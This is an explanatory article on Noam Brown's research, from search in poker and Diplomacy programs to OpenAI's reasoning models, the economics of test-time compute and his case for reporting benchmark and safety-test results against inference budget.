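# Noam Brown on test-time compute, reasoning models and the pace of AI progress

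## Poker, Diplomacy and the case for thinking before acting, 2012–2023

Noam Brown is a research scientist at OpenAI. He co-created the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, helped build one that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy, and later worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Since his poker years, he has argued that letting a system compute for longer before it acts can greatly improve its abilities, and that most AI researchers neglected this approach.

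Brown began his doctorate in 2012 and worked on poker with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm. When Carnegie Mellon University announced their six-player poker program in 2019, he was finishing the degree while working at Facebook's AI lab. He moved to OpenAI in 2023.

His argument depends on the difference between two uses of computation. Training compute is the computation used to build a system. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is what the finished system uses to work on a particular problem. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and does a similar amount of work for each token. If it answers immediately, it uses no more computation on a hard question than on an easy one with an answer of the same length.

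Game-playing programs had long used test-time compute for search, working out possible continuations before choosing a move. *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides for Brown's thesis, explains that a chess program looks about ten moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is and reasons backwards to the best move. This works because both players see the whole board, so a position's value doesn't depend on what happened earlier or what might have happened in other lines of play.

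Hidden cards break that assumption. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a coin game. Player 1 sees how the coin landed and may sell it, gaining $0.50 on heads and losing $0.50 on tails. If Player 1 doesn't sell, Player 2 guesses how it landed. A right guess costs Player 1 a dollar, and a wrong one earns Player 1 a dollar. Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, which holds Player 1 to an average of zero. If the two sale prices are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time instead. The guessing part of the game is the same in both cases, so a program that examines only the branch it has reached cannot find the right answer.

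### How Libratus played

Poker programs of the early 2010s mostly computed their strategies in advance. In a talk at Stanford, Brown recalled training bots for up to two months on thousands of processors, after which they played almost instantly from a lookup table. Their human opponents stopped to think about difficult decisions, sometimes for minutes. Brown wanted to know what a bot would gain from doing the same.

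Brown and Sandholm (2017) described the resulting program, Libratus, in *Science*. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve directly, so Libratus first shrinks the game by considering a limited set of bet sizes and grouping similar hands into "buckets". On the third of the four betting rounds, it groups 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets.

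It then plays this smaller game against itself, starting from random moves. After each simulated hand, it calculates how much more each alternative action would have earned, adds this to a running total for that action called regret, and chooses high-regret actions more often. Its average strategy gradually approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy the blueprint.

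Libratus follows the blueprint through the first two betting rounds. When it reaches the third, it builds a much finer model of the rest of the hand, with no grouping of cards, and solves it during play. To avoid the trap in the coin game, it adds an imaginary choice at the start of the model. For every hand the opponent might hold, she can play on or take a payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. The solver therefore has to find a strategy that gives her little reason to play on, whatever she holds.

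The quality of the new strategy depends on those payoffs. It is usually measured by exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimated payoffs are off by at most Δ, one version of the method produces a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one that changes only the re-solved parts of the game. Even a bad blueprint can give good estimates. In one cut-down poker game, a model 0.02% of the full size produced a first-player strategy that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced opening bet). Yet the same model estimated the second player's natural advantage at 35 thousandths, close to the true figure of about 37.

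Libratus computed a new solution whenever its opponent bet an amount outside its model. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size they knew. In a small test game, rounding left a program exploitable by 1.465 big blinds per hand, and computing a new solution reduced that to 0.119. Overnight, another component worked out responses to about three of the bet sizes its human opponents had used most.

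In January 2017 Libratus played four professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, over 20 days and 120,000 hands. It won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands and beat each of them individually.

The match tested the whole system, so it does not show how much of the winning margin came from search. A separate trial against Baby Tartanian8, the leading poker program of 2016, gives a better indication. Playing from the blueprint alone, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (margin of error 15). With its full real-time solving, it won by 63 (margin of error 28).

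### Six players, then seven

Libratus solved each situation through to the end of the hand, which takes too much computation with six players. Stopping the search earlier creates a problem that does not arise in chess. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate it with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player commits first, in secret. If she looks one move ahead and assumes that her opponent will mix the three options evenly, every choice appears worth zero. Always playing rock then seems as good as any other strategy, but it loses if the opponent switches to paper.

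Their program Pluribus uses a remedy that *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) introduced for two-player games. Where Pluribus's search stops, each player may choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced strategy therefore does badly within the search, because opponents can choose a continuation that exploits it.

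The blueprint for Pluribus took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server, at a cost of about $144. According to Brown's thesis slides, Libratus took 3 million core-hours, or about $100,000. Search accounts for only part of the difference, since Pluribus also used a faster form of self-play that gives less weight to the early, nearly random rounds. Pluribus played at the top level on 28 processor cores, spending between 1 and 33 seconds on each search.

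With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is purely empirical. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. This is good evidence that Pluribus was ahead (p = 0.028), but the size of its lead is uncertain.

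In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves simultaneously. A program that learns the game only by playing itself may settle on habits, or even a language, that no human partner understands. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in December 2022, describes Cicero, which joins a planner to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained the language model further on messages from about 40,000 online games.

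The link between the two parts is what Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent: a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. The planner predicts what everyone will do, picks Cicero's move and passes the intent to the language model, which writes a message to match. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or give too much away. To keep its predictions human, the planner assumes that each player *i* maximises

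U = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

where u(π) is the expected value of strategy π given what the others do, τ is a model of how people actually play, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much such departures cost. A large λ predicts typical human moves and a small one predicts strong moves.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Players did not know they were facing a program. Experts who rated its messages found 93% consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the board.

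These results show that a planner can steer a language model, but that is not enough to establish Brown's larger argument. Cicero planned moves in a game with known rules, and it considered a message's effects only on the current turn. Negotiations in the league lasted five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

### What search was worth

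Brown repeatedly cites a result from his work before Libratus. In the Stanford talk he showed a chart of exploitability against the number of buckets, which he compared to the number of parameters in a model. Making the model 100 times larger cut exploitability by about half, while adding search cut it by a factor of about seven. He said that getting the same gain from size alone would have required a model about 100,000 times larger. He had scaled his models up by about 100 times in his first three or four years as a doctoral student, and he now thought that work would "just be a footnote compared to adding search".

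A sevenfold cut takes about 2.8 halvings, because 2^2.8 is roughly 7. If each halving needs a model 100 times larger, the full cut needs a model 100^2.8, or about 400,000, times larger. Brown's round figure is, if anything, lower than his own slope implies.

The chart seems to be based on an experiment in the subgame-solving paper, which used a three-round version of hold'em. The slope matches closely, though the gain from search is somewhat under seven. Exploitability is measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The search column shows the strongest variant under the paper's stricter accounting.

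| Buckets | Without search | With search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 684.6 | 116.8 | 5.9 times |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 85.8 | 5.4 times |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 72.6 | 4.8 times |

Extending the trend in the second column gives a factor of about 150,000 for the smallest model and about 37,000 for the largest. So 100,000 is a fair summary of the trend, but nobody built the larger models, and the trend cannot continue indefinitely. Multiplying the largest model's 20,000 buckets by 37,000 gives about 740 million, but the game has only 55 million distinct situations at that stage. A model about 2,800 times larger would give every situation its own bucket, and a full solution of it would be almost impossible to exploit. The estimate is best read as a measure of how slowly results improved with size in the range that Brown could test.

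It also leaves out the extra computation that search requires every time the program plays. Libratus needed 1,200 processor cores during play. A larger blueprint requires extra computation only once, when it is built.

A different calculation for Go gives a similar figure. Brown cited DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which has an Elo rating of about 5,200 with search and about 3,000 without it. Superhuman play starts at around 3,600. His rule of thumb is that gaining 120 Elo points takes a doubling of either search or both model size and training. A gap of about 2,000 points is therefore nearly 17 doublings, or a factor of about 100,000.

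Brown thought poker researchers had overlooked such a large gain partly for cultural reasons, since their field had grown out of game theory rather than computer chess. Search also made every experiment slower and more expensive, and the annual competition that everyone wanted to win limited computing during play. The main reason, he thought, was that people underestimated the gain and would have guessed it was tenfold.

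### From games to language

By the time of the talk, Brown was applying the same reasoning to language models. Developers were spending millions of dollars on training and very little on each answer. He argued that people would gladly pay far more per answer for some problems, such as finding a new life-saving drug or proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The analogy with games is weakest for tasks that lack fixed rules and exact scores. The rules of poker list every legal move, so a program can simulate what comes next without error. Every hand ends in an exact count of chips, so the program can play millions of hands and learn which choices won chips. A request for a legal brief or a letter of condolence comes with neither. A program could write ten thousand drafts and still need a way to tell which was best. Mathematics and programming are closer to games, because a computer can check a proof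 or run a program.

In the poker experiment, search helped the crudest model the most, but language models may also need to reach a certain level of ability before reasoning works. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes on a later interview with Brown, says this kind of reasoning could only have worked after GPT-4.

Brown told the Stanford audience that nobody had a general method of search. Poker and Go each used a form of search built for that game. The closest method for language models was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Brown considered it a way to use extra computation, but he wanted something better.

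In late 2021 Brown told Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was more than ten years away. His reason was that there was no general way to scale test-time compute. By February 2023 he was making this argument in public. In Imbue's podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he said that researchers were scaling up training and model size "but the inference cost is still fixed", and that anyone who found a truly general way round this could expect "huge, huge gains".

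## Reasoning models from o1 to the Mathematical Olympiad, 2023–2025

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had the general method that Brown had asked for in February. He told Latent Space that by October or November he had seen conclusive signs that the company's new approach worked. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the reasoning model that resulted and its first. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely by trial and reward, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

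### What o1 added

Earlier models could already write out their steps when a user asked. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes what was new in o1 as large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. OpenAI did not publish the details of its algorithm, but it reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into easier ones and change approach when it got stuck.

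In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview from after the launch, Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers, described first seeing this. OpenAI had built several special-purpose systems for mathematics, and an early version of the new model beat them all. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and that it should step back. Lightman had doubted that a program that predicts one token at a time would ever do this. Brown said the team had discussed at length how to produce such backtracking, and that it appeared once they simply let the model think for longer.

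OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question test for strong high-school students. The table compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and with o1-preview, an early version of o1.

| Model | One answer per question | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

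These figures come from the announcement's appendix; the main text lists 12% for GPT-4o. o1 reached 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per question and ranked them with a learned scoring function.

Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by only about four points, because voting doesn't help unless the right answer already comes up more often than any wrong one. When each model had a single attempt, o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o.

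OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and against the compute used for each answer. Accuracy rose steadily in both charts, so a developer could improve results by using more compute both during training and when the model answered questions.

The gains varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 93% in physics, up from GPT-4o's 60%, but only 69% in biology, up from 62%. Human raters preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Brown's explanation is that long thinking helps most when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Thinking longer can help a person solve a Sudoku puzzle, for example, but not name the capital of Bhutan if they don't already know it.

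### Brown's part, and his timeline

Many people built o1, and the work began before Brown arrived. Sutskever and others at OpenAI had been trying reinforcement learning on language models for some time, and Brown says that a lot of the research leading to o1 did not work. Colleagues also disagreed about what they had found, with many valuing reinforcement learning because it could get more out of limited training data and giving less weight to test-time compute. Expanding the project meant taking scarce computing power away from other work, which made some people unhappy.

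Brown's particular contribution was to keep pushing for longer thinking. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that his early one-to-one meetings with Brown all seemed to be about test-time compute. At several points in the project, Brown asked, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?" When they tried it, the model got better.

The success of o1 removed the main reason for Brown's long AGI timeline. When he made that estimate in 2021, he assumed that a general method of reasoning would take a long time to find. Sutskever had thought it might not be that hard, and Brown now says he was "convinced incorrectly". In June 2025 he told Latent Space that progress since o1 had been roughly what he expected, and that he thought it would continue quickly.

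Outside evidence also suggests that the pace changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. After the first o1 models appeared, the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers were by then putting much of their best work into reasoning models.

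### Why progress need not stall

In October 2024, Brown took his case to a general audience in *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a talk at the TEDAI conference in San Francisco. Language models had improved through exponential increases in data and computing power, and many people expected progress to slow once larger training runs became too expensive. Brown argued, as he had at Stanford, that developers could also spend compute on each answer, and that some answers would justify a high price. He told Sequoia Capital that this way of scaling was still "pretty untapped". He thought o1-preview mattered more for what it implied about later models than for what it could do.

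In March 2025, Brown told a panel at an Nvidia conference that certain kinds of reasoning AI could have appeared 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived* (2025). TechCrunch first took him to mean models like o1, then issued a correction saying he was talking about his game-playing programs.

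The claim is plausible for games. Computing the blueprint for Pluribus took only about 12,000 core-hours. Processors were far slower 20 years earlier, but so small a computation suggests that the lack of algorithms was a bigger obstacle than the lack of hardware. Brown says that language models are different.

### The limits he accepts

Brown told Latent Space that reasoning training would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Researchers who tried chain of thought on very small models saw little benefit, and gains appeared only as the models grew. Brown compared this to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess, which would not help even if the pigeon had a thousand years. So test-time compute makes training more valuable but cannot replace it. It also cannot supply missing facts. If a person's date of birth is not stored in a model that has no web access, the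 model can only guess it.

Brown is also sceptical of elaborate scaffolds, the software that developers build around a model to combine many calls to it. Before o1, engineers worked hard on systems that called GPT-4o repeatedly to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models could then do the same job when given only the question, and Brown said that adding a scaffold often made the results worse. He expected better models to make many newer scaffolds obsolete too, and advised developers not to spend six months building something they might have to discard six months later.

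OpenAI's own results complicate this advice, because they show that simple sampling and selection were still useful, even if scaffolds that prescribe each step of the reasoning were not. The 93% on AIME depended on sampling 1,000 answers and ranking them. In the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a specially trained version of o1 wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, but would have averaged only 156 with random choices.

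Cost and waiting time are the remaining limits. If a model thinks for three weeks, its developers must wait three weeks for a test result before deciding what to try next. They can run some experiments in parallel, but many depend on earlier results. Brown called this "the strongest case for long timelines". The problem is worse in fields such as drug discovery, where researchers must also wait to see how a treatment affects people.

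Brown thought people underrated how much models could improve without thinking for much longer. OpenAI's later model o3 took longer than o1-preview on some questions, but not dramatically longer, and its answers were much better. He believed this was because it had become better at thinking.

### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Brown worked on it with Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, but said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the project was "mostly Alex". Wei had developed the central technique over about six months, despite some scepticism from colleagues, and the three made the final push in about two months. They also relied on OpenAI's larger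 training and infrastructure teams.

The Olympiad is harder for reinforcement learning than AIME because a program can instantly check AIME's whole-number answers, while someone has to follow the argument of an Olympiad proof. Wei said the first encouraging sign was progress on such hard-to-verify tasks. For the contest, OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists, three of whom graded each proof and unanimously judged it correct. Brown, who majored in mathematics, said he could not follow the proofs.

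The team chose to work in ordinary language rather than Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Brown considers Lean useful, but he wanted methods that would also work on problems that are hard to formalise. He contrasted this approach with his poker and Diplomacy programs, each of which took years and could do only one thing. The team planned to use the new techniques in OpenAI's other models.

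The system also used more test-time compute. Sonya Huang, who hosted the interview, said thinking time had increased from about a tenth of a minute to about 100 minutes in a year, roughly a thousandfold. The system ran computation in parallel too, with a multi-agent component that the team would not describe in detail. Since the training method, thinking time and parallel computation all changed, the medal alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

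The model did not solve problem six, even with a large amount of compute. Its response was that it had no answer, which Brown counted as progress. Mathematicians had complained to him that earlier reasoning models produced convincing but wrong proofs, which they had to check line by line. One Stanford professor had been sending him the same problem with each new release. The new model was the first to indicate that it couldn't solve the problem.

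Brown had already argued that reasoning models could succeed without easily checked answers. In the Latent Space interview, he gave the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes a report. His evidence was that people used it and could tell a good report from a bad one. The Olympiad is a stricter test because experts judged each answer. But a proof is either valid or not, so the result is limited evidence about tasks such as report writing, where readers may reasonably disagree about quality.

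Brown also returned to the problem of waiting for models to finish a test. Wei estimated that a mathematical research result might take a person 1,500 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for an Olympiad problem. A model that needed the same 1,500 hours would take about nine weeks to complete a single test.

### Ord's objection: what each gain costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought many people had misread OpenAI's o1 charts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he points out that their horizontal axes, which show compute, are logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain takes a constant multiple of the compute used for the one before, such as ten times as much, even though the line looks like steady progress.

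Suppose a model scores 20% on a test at a cost of $1 per problem, and every tenfold increase in cost adds 30 points. Its score is then 20 + 30 × log₁₀(C), where C is the cost per problem in dollars.

| Spending per problem | Score | Cost of the last 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | – |
| $10 | 50% | $9 |
| $100 | 80% | $90 |

The numbers are made up, but the slope is close to what Ord read from the o1 chart, where about 100 times more test-time compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. At that rate, each additional percentage point requires about 8% more test-time compute. The line must flatten as the score approaches 100%.

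Ord saw the same pattern in brute-force experiments, in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. He guessed that o1 did better than this, but said that OpenAI's charts offered little proof. The AIME results give his guess some support, since a majority vote over 64 attempts barely helped GPT-4o, but they don't settle the matter, because a majority vote is weaker than using a reliable checker to pick the best answer. With such a checker, brute force can be powerful. OpenAI's programming model scored 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50.

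His most striking example is o3's performance on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The high-compute version of o3 scored 88% but cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for about $3.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, describes his estimate that gains from reinforcement learning also require large increases in compute. In OpenAI's training chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope of the test-time chart. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times more training compute. Ord mainly sees reinforcement learning as a way to make longer chains of thought productive, "at a steep cost every time the AI system is deployed". As with search in poker, that cost recurs with every use, whereas a developer can spread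 the one-off cost of training over all its users.

Epoch AI accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought. It has less confidence in the factor of 10,000, which is based on a few points from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one later study, at much smaller scale, an improved method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Some of the benefit also requires no extra compute when the model is used. Ord acknowledges that people point out that reasoning models beat the models they were built from even with thinking turned off.

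### Value and falling prices

Brown's argument from value answers part of the objection. Nobody would pay $3,000 to solve a $3 puzzle, but a company might pay far more for a promising drug. He also accepts that returns diminish as a model thinks for longer, so progress increases slowly with the value of the answer. In the worked example, a question worth 1,000 times more than another justifies only three more tenfold increases in spending. Whether those are enough depends on the problem, and a buyer may not know in advance.

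Falling prices are a stronger reply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The full report, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, puts the average fall since 2023 at 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a model in the o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna could do about as well for 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates this as a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold over those 18 months.

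Prices have fallen much faster than Ord assumed. In January 2025 he expected costs to drop about fourfold a year, which meant o3's thousandfold cost disadvantage on ARC-AGI would take about five years to disappear. If costs fell 13-fold a year, it would take just under three.

The rate varies a lot between tests, however. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024. On FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring about 27% fell roughly threefold in the last eight months of 2025, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of cheap models, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and these tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

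These figures contradict Ord's claim that high running costs will be a lasting burden for any given level of ability, but cost still rises exponentially with ability. On his kind of chart, a fall in price moves the whole line to the left without making it steeper. In the worked example, a 13-fold fall would cut the cost of scoring 80% from $100 to about $7.70, but each further gain would still cost ten times as much as the last. The price data also cover only scores that some model has already reached. Anyone who wants a new level of ability has to pay the high initial price or wait for it to fall.

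Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, however, argues that a model's cost should be measured as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. A model that costs $100 to run on a task worth $10,000 is cheap, even if last year's model never cost more than $1 per task. By this measure, Ord's concern applies when the share rises, as it did with o3 on ARC-AGI, but not when models just take on larger tasks.

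Lower prices do less to reduce waiting time, the limit that worried Brown most. Shorter chains of thought save both time and money, but a cheaper chip that runs at the same speed does not shorten a three-week experiment.

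## Inference budgets, benchmarks and teams of agents, 2026

If a model does better the longer it thinks, its score on a test depends on its inference budget, meaning the tokens, money or time it may spend on each task. In his June 2026 essay *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that developers obscure this when they publish a single number for each model on each benchmark. He posted the essay on X and gave it as a talk at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

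The launch of GPT-5.5 prompted Brown to write the essay. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast interview about the essay, he recalled that people at first doubted the model was much better than GPT-5.4. OpenAI's table of results showed gains of only a few percentage points on some benchmarks. The doubts lasted a few hours, until people tried the model. Brown attributed the small gains to GPT-5.4 thinking for much longer at its maximum setting, which the table didn't show. At equal thinking time, he said, GPT-5.5 was a substantial improvement.

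One possible fix is to let every model think until its score stops rising. That was practical with GPT-3, which gained little from extra time. Brown said recent models with a reasonable scaffold can work for weeks before their scores level off on some benchmarks. In tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. As models improve, the plateau takes longer to reach.

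Brown therefore recommends plotting a model's score against its inference budget. He also wants benchmarks, and the preparedness frameworks that developers use for safety decisions, to account for realistic high-compute use. Where a full curve is impractical, evaluators can set a fixed budget. He says other researchers usually agree that results should be plotted against budget, but they keep publishing tables because everyone else does.

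Controlling for the budget also exposes an easy way to raise a score. A developer can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best answer and present the result as a better system. Brown asks whether that system still outperforms the original model when the original has five times as long to think.

He would accept tokens, cost or time on the horizontal axis, but the choice can change which model looks better. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from a large model usually costs more than one from a small model. Cost can be compared across models and with human wages, though prices change and include the seller's profit. Time matters most to a user who is waiting, but a developer can reduce it by running several copies at once, which costs more.

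### Which budget should a safety test use?

A preparedness framework sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Brown says developers wrote many of these frameworks around the time of ChatGPT, when spending $10 million on running a model would have achieved little more than spending $10. Now $10 million can achieve much more, and most frameworks do not specify a testing budget. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), his slides for a Stanford course, Brown puts typical safety-test budgets at under $100 and notes that a determined state could easily spend $10 million. He takes no position on whether developers should release such models anyway.

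He had made a similar argument in February 2026, during a dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google says Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel, and reported that the first version scored 45.1% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. According to Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, an upgraded version reached 85%. Critics complained that Google had released the upgrade without safety results. Brown thought they were missing the point, because anyone could run Deep Think ten times and take the most common answer, which would cost ten times as much and do better on many benchmarks than the released system.

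Deep Think turned out to be a poor example. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the upgrade used a newer model, Gemini 3.1, though people had assumed it was the existing Gemini 3 with a better scaffold. There was therefore a good case for new tests whatever the budget.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes safety results for Deep Think. On cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary model after testers accounted for inference costs. Even at high levels of inference, it showed no greater ability than the ordinary model. Extra compute, at least in the form Google tested, evidently does not increase every dangerous capability.

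High-budget testing is also expensive. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems and evaluators run each one 20 times to average out luck. Those 10,000 runs would cost $10 billion at $1 million each, or $1 million at $100 each. Brown proposes testing at affordable budgets and projecting the curve to the amounts a state might spend, $10 million or more.

Long runs delay safety tests as well as research. Brown says OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so a six-month test would finish after the model's successor was released, and competition discourages developers from waiting. Shorter runs can also delay evaluation. When OpenAI introduced /goal, a command that sets an agent working towards an objective, some tasks ran for over a week, and people did not realise how significant the feature was until those tasks finished.

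Brown believes that models already released have abilities nobody has discovered. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Others then got the disproof from GPT-5.5 by asking it for possible strategies and telling it to pursue a promising one. Brown guessed that using a scaffold to try every strategy automatically would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000. But the people steering GPT-5.5 already knew a disproof existed. A user who didn't know this would have had less reason to spend the money and more trouble choosing a strategy.

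He also expects that what only expensive tests can show today will soon be cheap. In his slides, he suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. At the average rate that Roodman and Bye measured, 13-fold a year, a fall that large would take about three and a half years, so Brown's one-year figure is possible but would be unusual.

### What the curves look like

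In a July 2026 note, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, says that if a model's score hardly changes with spending, evaluators can report it at any reasonable budget. If the score keeps rising, they need a measure that includes spending. One option is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person given the same money. This measure suits tasks where agents do better at low budgets and people do better at high ones, which METR suggests is the usual pattern today.

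METR also explains why curves are difficult to measure. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one with a day, so its progress at the end of the first day isn't equivalent to the result of a one-day test. Evaluators may struggle to score unfinished work if checking it is expensive. Results vary with the scaffold, and costs should include any experiments the agent runs.

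The most direct evidence on Brown's proposal comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger inference budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. The table shows average gains for six models on five of those benchmarks. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
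|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench seems small only because the budget rose by a factor of 1.4. All six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, a 625-fold larger budget made almost no difference, so one score is enough with this setup. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and gains varied widely between models.

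A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and most of the benchmarks counted a task as solved if any answer was right. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Large budgets may therefore be especially useful to someone who can check the result, such as a hacker who can see whether an attack worked.

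McFadyen and colleagues' results also support Brown's claim that the plateau is moving. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off at smaller budgets, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

They then looked at three ways newer models might be better. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on five. They were more efficient on only four, with no clear gain on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

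These findings complicate the GPT-5.5 example, which is mainly about efficiency. The study did not include GPT-5.5, so Brown may still be right about that model. His broader point holds up better, since newer models often show their advantage on hard tasks at large budgets, and a low-budget score can miss it.

Single scores can also exaggerate progress if newer models cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* estimates this effect for models tested between April 2024 and November 2025. The researchers measured how quickly scores improved, then repeated the calculation with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On the science test GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement among the models offering the best value. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. Record scores rose only 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores on AIME-style mathematics problems,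 and 12% faster on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

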